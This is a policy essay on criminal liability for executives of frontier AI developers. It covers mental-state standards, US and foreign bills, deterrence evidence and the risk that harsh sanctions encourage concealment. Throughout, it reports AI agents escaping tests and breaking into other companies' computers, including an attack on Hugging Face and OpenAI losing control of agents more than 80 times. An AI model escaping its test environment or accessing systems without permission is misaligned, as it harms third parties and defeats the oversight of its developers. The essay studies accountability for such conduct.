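American lawyers commonly distinguish four of these mental states, following the Model Penal Code, a 1962 model law that many US states have partly copied. Suppose a research director approves a test of an internal AI agent, and during the test the agent breaks into another company's computers.

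| State of mind | Meaning | The director in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The person's aim is to bring about the result | Wants the agent to steal the other company's files |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of the result | Doesn't want the files, but has seen the agent break in on every earlier run |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and ignores it | Has read that the agent escaped in 3 of 100 earlier runs, and runs the test without monitoring |
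| Negligence | The person is unaware of a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Never opened the report about the escapes |

Recklessness and criminal negligence both require a gross departure from how a reasonable person would behave. An ordinary mistake might lose the developer a civil case, but it would not normally be a crime. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the break-in, the director has none of the four states of mind.

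The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally or knowingly access a computer without permission. Les Leopold argues in Common Dreams that this leaves a potential loophole for a developer that says it did not know what its program would do. The reckless director would probably escape conviction under this law, even if prosecutors could prove the director had read the report.

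A programmer can be convicted for a break-in carried out by a program. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. He had not meant to cause damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no permission to use. The Hugging Face attack differs because OpenAI apparently never meant its agents to leave the test.

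Deliberately avoiding the facts is not a complete defence, because American courts can treat people as knowing something if they believed it was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it. A director who expected a 3% chance that an AI system would escape would not meet this test, because they did not believe an escape was highly probable.

Leopold points to a California law, AB 316, that deals with part of this problem by stopping defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and the law does not apply to criminal trials.

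### Disobeying an order

Prosecutors can prove a guilty mind more easily when the crime is disobeying an order. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would punish anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order, or wilfully directs, induces or procures a violation, with up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both. Prosecutors would need to show only that the defendant knew about the order and deliberately broke it, not that the defendant foresaw what the model would do.

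This could apply to a chief executive who told staff to keep selling a suspended model, and to an engineer who knowingly restarted it. An engineer who honestly believed the order did not cover a particular model would have a good defence. That belief could be reasonable, because an order also covers later models trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, and people could disagree about what counts as substantial.

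The clause would not apply to the director in the example, because no order was in force during the test. It punishes people who ignore a danger the government has already identified, but the careless testing that creates the danger usually happens before then.

Britain has proposed something similar for online platforms. Smalley reports in *UK government threatens tech bosses with jail time* that the government submitted an amendment to a crime bill after the Grok scandal. As submitted, senior executives could face prison, a fine or both if their platform failed, without reasonable excuse, to comply with an order from the regulator Ofcom to remove intimate images shared without consent. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's February plan had mentioned only fines and blocking the service. The amendment could affect a frontier developer that also runs a social network, but it does not cover training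 or testing models.

### Lying to officials

An executive can already go to prison for lying to the US government about a model. Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a federal crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in most cases. The law applies even when the developer had no duty to talk to the agency, so it covers statements made during the voluntary tests that the government now runs. Prosecutors need to prove what the executive knew when making the statement, and emails may show this fairly clearly.

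Lying to investors can bring a longer sentence. In 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, of defrauding investors, and a judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. The same jury acquitted her of defrauding patients, some of whom had received unreliable results. An AI executive might go to prison for lying to shareholders about safety rather than for harming the public.

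In 2024, California considered a criminal penalty for lying about frontier models. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, originally required developers to certify under penalty of perjury that they were complying with its safety rules. Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison. Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software.

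That warning was misleading, because perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, and an honest mistake about a model would not qualify. But the prospect of jail became one of the most effective arguments against the bill. In August 2024 the Assembly's Appropriations Committee removed the perjury clause and left only civil penalties for false statements. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill the following month. Its successor, SB 53, also punishes false statements only with civil penalties.

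### Officers who could have prevented the violation

In a few areas of American law, a court can convict an executive who neither took part in a violation nor knew about it. This rule, the responsible corporate officer doctrine, comes mainly from two Supreme Court cases about food and drugs.

Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that repackaged medicines and shipped some that were mislabelled or too weak. A jury convicted him even though it could not agree whether the company was guilty, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four in 1943. His punishment was a fine and 60 days' probation.

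John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him, but when they returned two months later there were still signs of rats. Park said he had made sure the responsible staff were dealing with the problem and could not have done anything more constructive. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he had been fined $250. It held that the government had to show that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to prevent the violation would have a defence.

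Sentences are usually light, and a first offence under the food and drug law carries at most a year in prison. The three Purdue Frederick executives whom the government excluded from health programmes over OxyContin received probation. Prison sentences are rare, but four executives of Synthes, a medical device company, got five to nine months after the company illegally tested a bone cement and three patients died during surgery. Two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, got three months each after their company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak.

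The doctrine is currently of little use to prosecutors in frontier AI cases. Courts have applied it mainly to food, drugs and pollution, where statutes already set safety duties and make it a crime to break them. Congress would have to write a similar offence for AI, such as testing a dangerous agent without properly isolating it from the internet. The director who never opened the report could then be guilty, and perhaps the chief executive too. But Congress probably could not attach a ten-year sentence to such an offence because, as Slabe notes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), the Supreme Court presumes that an offence requires fault when the penalties and stigma are severe.

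Some countries allow much longer sentences for negligence that kills. Australia, for example, has workplace manslaughter offences that carry up to 25 years in prison for company officers. These offences are easier to prove in a small business. The first company convicted of workplace manslaughter in the state of Victoria was a stonemasonry firm whose only director had been driving the forklift that killed a worker. The court convicted the director of a lesser safety offence, so he did not go to prison.

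A similar law for AI would punish executives for fatal negligence, but it would not apply to an attack that hurt nobody. At a large developer, prosecutors would also have to show which officer's negligence caused the death, even though dozens of people may have worked on the safeguard that failed.

### Recklessness and the superintelligence ban

The Sanders-Casar bill would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years, the longest of the AI proposals in Congress. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, the penalty would apply to "certain company decisionmakers" and to individuals outside a company if they recklessly violate the law. The sponsors introduced the bill in September 2026,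 and it is still in committee.

Recklessness is a better standard for this kind of offence than knowledge. Nobody can be practically certain what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so a law that required knowledge would rarely apply to the person who approved the training. But a recklessness standard could make much ordinary development legally risky for executives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human thinking and any that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An executive who thought there was a 5% chance that the next model would meet that definition might be reckless to train it.

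Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, executives would find it hard to claim they did not know about the risk. They might do better to argue that the definition is too vague, since American courts can strike down a criminal law that ordinary people cannot understand.

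"Decisionmaker" would clearly cover a chief executive who ordered a forbidden training run. It is less clear whether the term would cover a director who voted for the budget, or the head of a safety team who approved the test results. Limiting the penalty to decision-makers would at least protect junior engineers from prison for carrying out their employer's plans.

| Law or proposal | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum for an individual | Status |
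|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Breaking a restriction such as the June letter | Wilful | 20 years | In force |
| US false statements law | Lying to a federal agency | Knowing and wilful | 5 years in most cases | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Violating an emergency order, or directing a violation | Wilful | 10 years | House bill |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Violating the pause or the ban | Reckless | 20 years | In committee |
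| UK amendment | Failing to comply with Ofcom decisions on intimate images | Without a reasonable excuse | Prison, a fine or both | Submitted to a crime bill in 2026 |
| California, SB 1047 | Falsely certifying compliance | Knowing | 4 years | Clause removed, then bill vetoed, in 2024 |

### Offences that only a company can commit

Convicting a company of a crime does not send anyone to prison. In 2020 Pacific Gas and Electric, a California power company, pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire its equipment started. The court fined it about $3.5 million, and prosecutors charged none of its executives.

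Even convicting the company usually requires a guilty person. In the United States, a company is responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit. English law is narrower and depends on what senior managers did. Slabe points out that both systems require a human with a guilty mind, so a developer may escape conviction if only its AI agent did anything wrong.

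Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, has proposed treating an AI system like an employee. If a company controls the system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct would count as the company's own. Courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful behaviour. If a developer's agents had broken into other companies' computers 20 times and the developer kept running them in the same way, a court might conclude that the developer knew they would do it again.

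Slabe admires this proposal but doubts that it would work well. A pattern may be hard and expensive to prove, and there may be no pattern before a first disaster. Prosecutors would also have to fit an AI system's behaviour into the definition of a crime written for humans. Because the company would be guilty of whatever its agent did, the quality of its safeguards would not affect the verdict.

Slabe would instead create an offence of failing to prevent harm, modelled on a 2023 British fraud law. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant company had developed the system and deployed it, even if only internally. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm.

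In the example, prosecutors would no longer have to prove what the director knew. The developer would have to explain why it ran the test without monitoring after three escapes, and it would have the records to do so. A court could order a convicted developer to withdraw a model, or put the developer on probation and make it build a supervised compliance programme.

If Congress copied SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, Slabe's proposed offence would not cover the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. The offence would go further than the American precedent Slabe cites. TD Bank pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, but that crime requires the failure to be wilful, whereas Slabe's offence would require the company to prove that it had taken care.

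### Prosecuting the right person

Supporters of prosecution argue that AI executives are knowingly risking other people's safety to make money. Leopold thinks that one serious prosecution could change the industry's behaviour almost immediately. Slabe adds that victims may have good reasons not to sue. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI after the attack, which made sense for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. A private settlement may repair the damage, but it does not publicly establish that anyone did wrong.

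Another opinion article in Common Dreams compares careless AI testing to drunk driving. The comparison is useful because police can arrest a drunk driver who has not hit anyone. Two directors who run the same reckless test are equally to blame, even if only one director's AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems. But drivers can know the legal blood alcohol limit, while frontier developers have no comparable limit. A criminal law on reckless testing would be fairer if it specified the safeguards developers must have.

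The main objection is that prosecutors may charge the person who is easiest to convict instead of the one most to blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators had also blamed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers, but nobody from its management faced charges.

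At a frontier developer, the equivalent of Vasquez might be an engineer who missed an alert after executives had halved the monitoring team. The engineer's mistake would be in the logs, while each executive could say they had relied on someone else's advice. The responsible officer doctrine shifts blame to executives, but an executive could also be convicted under it after delegating the problem to apparently competent staff, as Park did.

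A law could make both mistakes less likely by requiring a named senior executive to approve each dangerous test after reading a written account of the risks and safeguards. Prosecutors would then have evidence of what that person knew, and an engineer could show who had accepted the risk. The executive would need the authority to stop the test. Otherwise, a company could give the job to someone it was willing to let take the blame.

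## Does the threat of prison change how executives run companies?

A law that holds a named executive responsible for dangerous tests will prevent harm only if it makes that person more careful. Executives certainly fear prison, but it is harder to show that this fear makes them run safer companies. The threat has had mixed results in the countries and industries that have tried it.

### Why punish the individual as well?

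A company can pay a fine and can quietly repay an executive's personal fine through a bonus or pay rise, but neither it nor its insurer can serve a prison sentence. Werden, Hammond and Barnett (2011), who all worked at the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, report in *Deterrence and Detection of Cartels* that a very senior executive made this point to a former head of the Division. He said the company could take care of him if he faced only a financial penalty, but once prosecutors threatened his liberty, "there is nothing that the company can do for me".

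The standard economic analysis is Polinsky and Shavell's *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (1993). It assumes a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes. Such a company already wants careful employees, so if it could discipline them severely enough, punishing them in court would add nothing. But often the worst it can do is dismiss them, and they may easily find another job.

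In the article's example, carelessness raises the chance of a $500,000 accident from 1% to 4%. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 and reduces the expected harm by $15,000, so it is clearly worthwhile for society. But the employee will take care only if

(0.04 − 0.01) × L > $2,000

where L is the amount the employee loses if there is an accident. L therefore has to exceed about $67,000. If the company can only withhold a year's pay of roughly $32,000, the employee will be careless. If the state can also collect a $100,000 fine, the employee will take care.

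The company gains from this too. It has to pay the employee an extra $1,000 a year for the risk of being fined, but it pays for fewer accidents, and its total cost per unit falls from $50,000 to $38,000.

Prison can add to deterrence when a large enough fine would exceed everything a person owns. Polinsky and Shavell would punish employees only for negligence, while making the company pay for every accident. Careful employees would then have nothing to fear, and the threat of prison could deter negligence without anyone being imprisoned. In practice, courts make mistakes, so managers may take excessive precautions or give up worthwhile activities to avoid a wrongful conviction.

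The article assumes that even top executives are unlikely to be worth several million dollars, except perhaps at very large companies. The founders of the leading AI developers hold shares worth billions, so in theory a large enough personal fine could deter them. By this reasoning, the case for prison is stronger for an engineer with modest savings who could cause a billion-dollar accident, though few people would want to threaten the engineer with prison first. A different argument for threatening founders with prison is that a company whose founders control the votes, as Anthropic's do, may be unable to discipline them.

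### Paying people to take the risk

Paying employees more to risk prison doesn't remove their incentive to be careful. In the example, the extra pay is part of a wage that the employee forfeits after an accident, so an accident would cost them about $133,000, including the $100,000 fine. If the company promised to repay the fine afterwards, most of that incentive would disappear. The company couldn't give back a year spent in prison, although it could promise a great deal of money for it.

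High pay might still attract executives who worry less than most people about prison. A company could also move dangerous decisions down to someone with less influence. The law can partly prevent this by naming the people at the top, as South Korea has done.

### Workplace deaths in South Korea

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect on 27 January 2022. If a worker dies because a company's safety system was inadequate, the responsible manager faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $700,000). According to Construction Law International's *Country Updates* (2024), those responsible can include chief executives, presidents and chief safety officers. A chief executive could therefore try to shift the blame to the chief safety officer.

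By the end of 2024, courts had ruled in 31 cases and convicted in 29 of them. Bizhankook, a Korean business news site, reports that only four of the convictions led to actual prison terms. Judges suspended the sentence in 23 cases and imposed fines in the other two. The one-year minimum was much less severe in practice than it sounds, because about 80% of those convicted would serve their sentence only if they got into further trouble.

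None of the rulings involved a company with 1,000 or more employees, according to Asia Economy. Twenty-seven cases involved companies with 50 to 299 employees, and the other four involved slightly larger ones. Large companies may be absent because they have better safety systems, but they can also afford better lawyers, and their cases may take longer. Anthropic, with about 5,300 employees, would be in the group where no executive had yet been convicted.

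Sentencing has since become somewhat tougher. Daeryun Law, a Korean law firm, describes a case in which a company's representative director received one year in prison, the fifteenth judgment to impose an actual prison term. In September 2025 a trial court sentenced the head of Aricell, a small battery maker, to 15 years over a factory fire that killed 23 people. But most cases move slowly. The research service of South Korea's National Assembly found in 2025 that officials were still investigating nearly three-quarters of about 1,250 cases.

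Deaths have not fallen much. At the 20 largest construction companies, 33 workers died in 2022, 28 in 2023 and 35 in 2024, according to a news report republished by Daeryun Law. Numbers this small can vary a lot by chance, and they are not adjusted for how much the companies built.

National figures allow a better comparison because the law did not apply to all workplaces at once. Jeon reported in Asia Economy that a compromise in parliament gave workplaces with fewer than 50 employees an extra two years and exempted those with fewer than five. The labour ministry's figures for fatal accidents also divide workplaces at 50 employees, except that they classify building sites by project value.

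| Workplaces | Deaths in 2021, before the law | 2022 | 2023 | Change from 2021 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more employees, covered from January 2022 | 248 | 256 | 244 | −2% |
| Fewer than 50 employees, not yet covered | 435 | 388 | 354 | −19% |

Deaths fell faster where the threat of prison did not apply, which is some evidence that a minimum prison sentence does not quickly make workplaces safer. This is not a controlled experiment, since small companies may have been preparing for 2024, and a slowdown in construction may have affected them more. The comparison also cannot rule out a slow improvement as companies hire safety staff and replace equipment.

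### Price-fixing cartels

Supporters of prison for executives most often cite the American campaign against cartels, which are secret agreements between competitors to fix prices or share out customers. Ginsburg and Wright (2014), a federal judge and a member of the Federal Trade Commission, agreed with the Justice Department that jail is the greatest single deterrent to cartels. They saw little to gain from raising corporate fines further.

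Some international cartels reportedly left the United States out of their schemes because their members feared American prisons. The OECD's *Criminalisation of cartels and bid rigging conspiracies* (2020), a background paper for competition officials, calls this evidence anecdotal and notes that there is no systematic evidence that criminal penalties for individuals deter cartels.

The stories have other weaknesses. The United States also lets victims sue for three times their losses, often in large class actions, so conspirators had a financial reason to stay away. A cartel that avoids the United States may still overcharge people everywhere else. An AI developer might similarly respond to a criminal law by moving its riskiest tests abroad.

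Some of the biggest cartels operated in the United States, including a group of vitamin manufacturers that fixed prices around the world for nearly ten years. But its European members had little reason to expect prison at the time. The first foreign executive to accept an American prison term for joining an international cartel did so in May 1999, in the vitamin case (Hammond, 2010, *The Evolution of Criminal Antitrust Enforcement Over the Last Two Decades*).

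Prison then became much more likely. In the 1990s, about 37% of the defendants in the Antitrust Division's cases went to jail, for an average of eight months. In 2009, 80% did, for an average of two years. Yet Connor (2008), in *The United States Department of Justice Antitrust Division's Cartel Enforcement*, found that the number and size of discovered cartels were increasing. That could mean that prison was not deterring people, or that investigators had become better at catching them. Nobody can tell which from these figures, because they leave out the cartels that remain secret.

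The threat of prison probably helps investigators find cartels. Since 1993, the first company to confess has been able to avoid prosecution, and its executives can avoid it too if they cooperate. Each conspirator must therefore worry that another will confess first. An executive facing prison has a far stronger reason to confess than one whose employer would pay a fine. Werden and colleagues report that leniency applicants assisted the investigations behind more than 90% of the fines imposed since 1996.

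This would be harder to reproduce in AI because one developer can run a reckless test by itself, whereas a cartel needs several companies. But a law could offer immunity to the first employee who reports such a test, as the Antitrust Division has done for individuals involved in cartels since 1994.

### Signing for the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed American company to certify its accounts personally. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the offence is wilful. Some people want a similar rule for AI, under which an executive would certify that a model had passed its safety tests.

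In the summer of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of several hundred of the largest companies to certify their accounts under oath. Investors did not seem to learn much from these first certifications. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) compared companies that certified early with those that did not, and found no meaningful difference in how their shares behaved. Investors may already have known which companies to distrust, so this does not show that executives ignored the threat.

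There is better evidence that accounting changed. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies' use of accounting estimates to flatter their profits rose until 2002 and then fell. But companies then did more to raise reported profits by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. This is usually legal and can do the company more harm. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created a new regulator for auditors and required stricter internal controls, so the threat of prison was only one possible cause of either change.

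The fraud at HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, shows that the threat of prison can influence some people even when prosecutors fail to convict the person in charge. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, senior officers who were worried about the new certification went to the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, in mid-2002, and he agreed to stop insisting on inflated earnings. Five former finance chiefs later pleaded guilty, and several testified against him. He said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of all the charges it considered.

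### Senior bankers in Britain

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to hold senior bankers responsible because so many decisions had passed through committees. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, requires each bank to state in writing what each of its top managers is responsible for. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A separate offence carries up to seven years in prison for a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail. No senior manager is known to have been convicted of it.

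In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, published its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the rules had improved individual behaviour. That is encouraging, but the firms were answering their own regulator and had a reason to report improvement. The evaluation also could not compare these firms with similar banks outside the regime.

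Penalties have been rare. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter to the bank, and he kept his job. If British bankers did become more careful, the threat of prison is unlikely to be the main reason. They may have responded to being named as responsible for particular duties, or to the risk of a ban from the industry. An AI law could assign duties to named executives and allow industry bans without creating a new crime.

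### The arrest of Pavel Durov

French police arrested Pavel Durov, the billionaire who owns and runs the messaging service Telegram, after he landed at an airport near Paris on 24 August 2024. Four days later, judges placed him under formal investigation for offences that included complicity in running a platform for illegal transactions by organised groups, which carries up to 10 years in prison. They set bail at €5 million, which he could easily afford, but they also ordered him to report to the police twice a week and barred him from leaving France, a restriction he could not pay to lift.

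Telegram was long known for refusing to cooperate with governments. On 6 September it removed a feature for finding strangers nearby, which scammers had misused. On 23 September it announced that it would give the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Its published policy had previously covered only terrorism suspects. In December it joined a British scheme for detecting images of child sexual abuse, after declining for years.

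By its own figures, Telegram fulfilled 14 requests from American authorities in the first nine months of 2024, affecting 108 users. By the end of the year the total had risen to 900 requests, affecting 2,253 users, so almost all of the disclosures came in the three months after the new policy.

Durov said that Telegram had been able to disclose such data in most countries since 2018, and that European requests had increased because more authorities had begun sending them to the right address. This may explain part of the rise, since police forces that had given up on Telegram must have heard about the arrest and tried again. Telegram was also under pressure from South Korea, where police were investigating sexual deepfakes on the service, and Durov had talked about selling shares to the public.

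Still, the arrest was probably a major cause, because Telegram had resisted governments for a decade and then changed within a month. France had not yet tried Durov when it lifted his travel ban in November 2025. The arrest and the ban seem to have driven the change, while a long sentence was only a distant possibility.

Durov's case is weaker evidence about deterrence before an arrest. The threat of prosecution had not made him cooperate earlier, perhaps because hardly anyone in his position had been arrested. The threat also depended on his visiting France. X had closed its Brazilian office the same month Durov was arrested, citing a similar threat.

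Governments can restrict the travel of executives who stay abroad to avoid prosecution. Hammond (2006), in *Charting New Waters in International Cartel Prosecutions*, describes how American prosecutors put foreign suspects on border watch lists and ask Interpol to circulate notices for their arrest. Some executives pleaded guilty partly because they could not bear these restrictions. Most leaders of American AI companies live in the United States, so American authorities would not need to wait for them to enter the country.

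### Lawyers and pardons

A rich defendant can make prison less likely and delay it considerably. The company normally pays for an executive's defence, and its insurance usually covers the legal fees until a final conviction. Elizabeth Holmes of Theranos was charged in June 2018 and entered prison in May 2023, nearly five years later. An AI developer might release several generations of models in that time.

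Prosecutors may also charge someone well below the top, as they did after the Uber crash. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, they charged only one person, Mark Forkner, a technical pilot accused of misleading regulators. A jury acquitted him in 2022. *Should Price Fixers Finally Go to Prison?*, an analysis of American cartel cases, suggests that repeat offenders were less likely than others to receive a prison sentence.

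In the United States, a convicted executive can also hope for a pardon. Presidents have long pardoned business figures, but since January 2025 President Trump has done so unusually early and often:

- Trevor Milton, the founder of the electric lorry company Nikola, had been sentenced to four years for defrauding investors. He was free during his appeal when Trump pardoned him in March 2025, so he never went to prison. He and his wife had given more than $1.8 million to support Trump's campaign.
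- Trump pardoned the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX in the same month, along with the company itself, which had been fined $100 million.
- Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the much larger exchange Binance, had already served four months when Trump pardoned him in October 2025.
- Tim Leiweke, who ran the venue company Oak View Group, was charged in July 2025 with rigging the bidding for a university arena. Trump pardoned him that December, before any trial.

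Leiweke's pardon weakens the threat of prison in the area where American prosecutors had worked hardest to make it believable. If an executive thinks there is a 10% chance of conviction and a 50% chance of a pardon if convicted, the chance of a lasting punishment is only 5%. An executive on good terms with the White House may put it lower still, but one who has quarrelled with the administration cannot count on a pardon.

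A president can pardon only federal crimes, so they could not pardon an executive convicted under state law or release one held in France. The longest prison sentences proposed for AI executives are in federal bills, so a president could pardon anyone who received one.

### Probability or length of sentence?

A cartel member can make a fortune from a crime that usually goes undetected. The American Antitrust Institute (2014), a group that favours strong competition law, cites research that puts the probability of detection at 20% to 24%. An analysis of 75 cartels found that American penalties were 9% to 21% as large as they needed to be to deter cartels. On those figures, even catching every cartel would barely be enough, which seems to support harsher sentences.

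But this kind of calculation has to put a dollar value on prison time. One pair of researchers valued a year at $2 million, and Werden and colleagues replied that some defendants had spent more than that on lawyers alone. The value matters even more for a founder. Suppose a founder owns 1% of a company worth $1.1 trillion, and an illegal early release would raise the company's value by 1%. The founder would gain $110 million. A 10% chance of five years in prison would deter the founder only if they would pay more than $220 million to avoid each year, which is quite believable for someone worth $11 billion.

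Raising the probability of prison is likely to work better than lengthening the sentence. A 10% chance of one year in prison and a 1% chance of ten years come to the same expected time, but the first makes arrest, public trial, a criminal record and the end of a career ten times as likely. The OECD notes the argument that even a short term may be enough to deter executives, because so much of the punishment is disgrace. Executives who dislike risk might in theory respond more to the longer sentence, but only if they think about it.

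The threat of prison apparently leaves many executives' behaviour unchanged. In Australia, which made cartels a crime in 2009, a survey found that many businesspeople did not know the law well or expect to be caught. Beaton-Wells and Parker's *Justifying criminal sanctions for cartel conduct* concluded that this raised serious questions about claims of deterrence. Hammond recalls secret recordings of a cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, whose members openly mocked the authorities. They knew they were breaking the law and carried on because they did not expect to be caught.

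The length of a prison sentence matters up to a point, since a sentence that judges nearly always suspend, as in South Korea, may not deter anyone. But beyond a year or two of real prison time, there is little evidence that a longer maximum would make executives more careful. A government that wants AI executives to take the threat seriously would probably do better to hire investigators who understand frontier models than to raise the maximum sentence from 10 years to 20.

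## Could severe sanctions make AI less safe?

A severe sanction could leave AI more dangerous than a mild one would, in several ways. For example, even expert investigators of an AI accident have to get most of their evidence from the developer's own logs, and a developer that could lose its licence over what those logs contain has a reason not to read them. Most of these problems have remedies, but the remedies tend to make the sanction milder or slower.

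### Concealment

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that holding a company liable for its employees' crimes can discourage it from looking for those crimes. Internal checks lower the company's expected penalty by deterring employees, but raise it by uncovering crimes that the authorities would have missed. If the second effect is larger, a higher penalty will lead the company to check less.

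Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that one of its AI agents broke into another company's computers during past tests. If the developer searches its logs, it will find any break-in and have to report it. If it doesn't search, there is a 20% chance that someone else will discover the break-in, if there was one. Searching is worth $20 million to the developer on average, because the developer can fix the fault early.

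| Penalty for a break-in | Expected penalty with a search | Expected penalty without a search | Does it search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $2 million | Yes |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $20 million | No |

The larger penalty would presumably make the developer more careful in future tests, but it would also stop the developer from finding out what happened in past ones.

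Outsiders know about many AI incidents only because developers searched their logs and disclosed what they found. OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, and the same office is now suing it. The attack on Hugging Face might have led to a lawsuit anyway, but another developer could still conclude that it is safer not to count how often it loses control of its agents.

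A discount for self-reporting can restore the incentive to search. If a developer that reports its own break-in receives at most 20% of the full penalty, searching no longer raises its expected penalty, because it already had a 20% chance of getting caught. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) describes how several areas of American law had already reduced liability for companies that reported wrongdoing or had compliance programmes. Some states also gave legal privilege to companies' environmental audits.

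A discount on revocation is harder to offer, since a regulator cannot revoke 20% of a licence. The law could instead cap the penalty for a developer that promptly reports an accident at a temporary suspension of the model involved.

American aviation has had a similar bargain since 1976. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can send a confidential report to NASA, which removes the names and has no power to punish anyone. If the Federal Aviation Administration learns of the violation some other way, it will not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate, as long as the pilot reported it within 10 days. This protection excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. A version for AI with the same exclusions would encourage developers to report near misses, such as an agent that escaped but did no damage, without protecting a developer that had knowingly run a reckless test.

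Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers, mainly those whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Whistleblowers would not solve the problem alone. If they raised the chance of discovery without a search from 20% to 60%, searching would still add $40 million to the expected $1 billion penalty, twice what the search is worth. They also cannot report a break-in that nobody at the company has noticed, but they can report that nobody is looking, and the law could make that an offence. OpenAI itself has asked California to impose a duty to monitor tests, which would let a regulator punish deliberate ignorance more severely than an honestly reported accident. Arlen and Kornhauser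 (2022), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, argue that the law can deter misconduct, whether through formal penalties or by expressing society's disapproval, only if governments reliably detect it.

### Nothing left to lose

According to an old English proverb, one might as well hang for a sheep as for a lamb. When both thefts carried the death penalty, a thief had no reason to steal only the lamb. Economists use the term "marginal deterrence" for the effect of threatening a larger penalty for a worse offence.

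Suppose a developer loses its licence for any breach, and it misses an incident-reporting deadline by a day. It can report late and lose the licence, or hide the incident and perhaps keep it. The severe penalty gives developers a good reason to report on time, but it gives any developer that has missed the deadline an equally good reason never to report.

The Sanders-Casar bill may have this problem, because its "corporate death penalty" would apply to any company that violated the pause or the ban. A company that had trained a model slightly beyond the limit would already face dissolution, and could face no worse penalty for training a far more powerful one. Longer prison sentences could still deter its executives, if judges imposed them.

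The obvious remedy is to match the penalty to the seriousness of the violation. The FRONTIER Act does this, with a small daily penalty for failing to register and a far larger one for defying an emergency order. Because the penalties accumulate daily, a company already in violation would still save money by stopping sooner.

Grading penalties by severity usually means lowering the penalty for minor offences, which makes those offences more attractive. A regulator can partly avoid this by investigating serious offences more intensively, so that a company is more likely to be caught if it goes further. It can also promise to let a company keep its licence if it stops and confesses.

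### Relocation and unlicensed rivals

A licence sanction might also shift dangerous work to developers the regulator cannot reach. When GPT-4 was still a leading model, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers would ignore a licensing rule. To catch them, governments would have to monitor data centres, which would require international cooperation and increasingly intrusive surveillance as training became cheaper.

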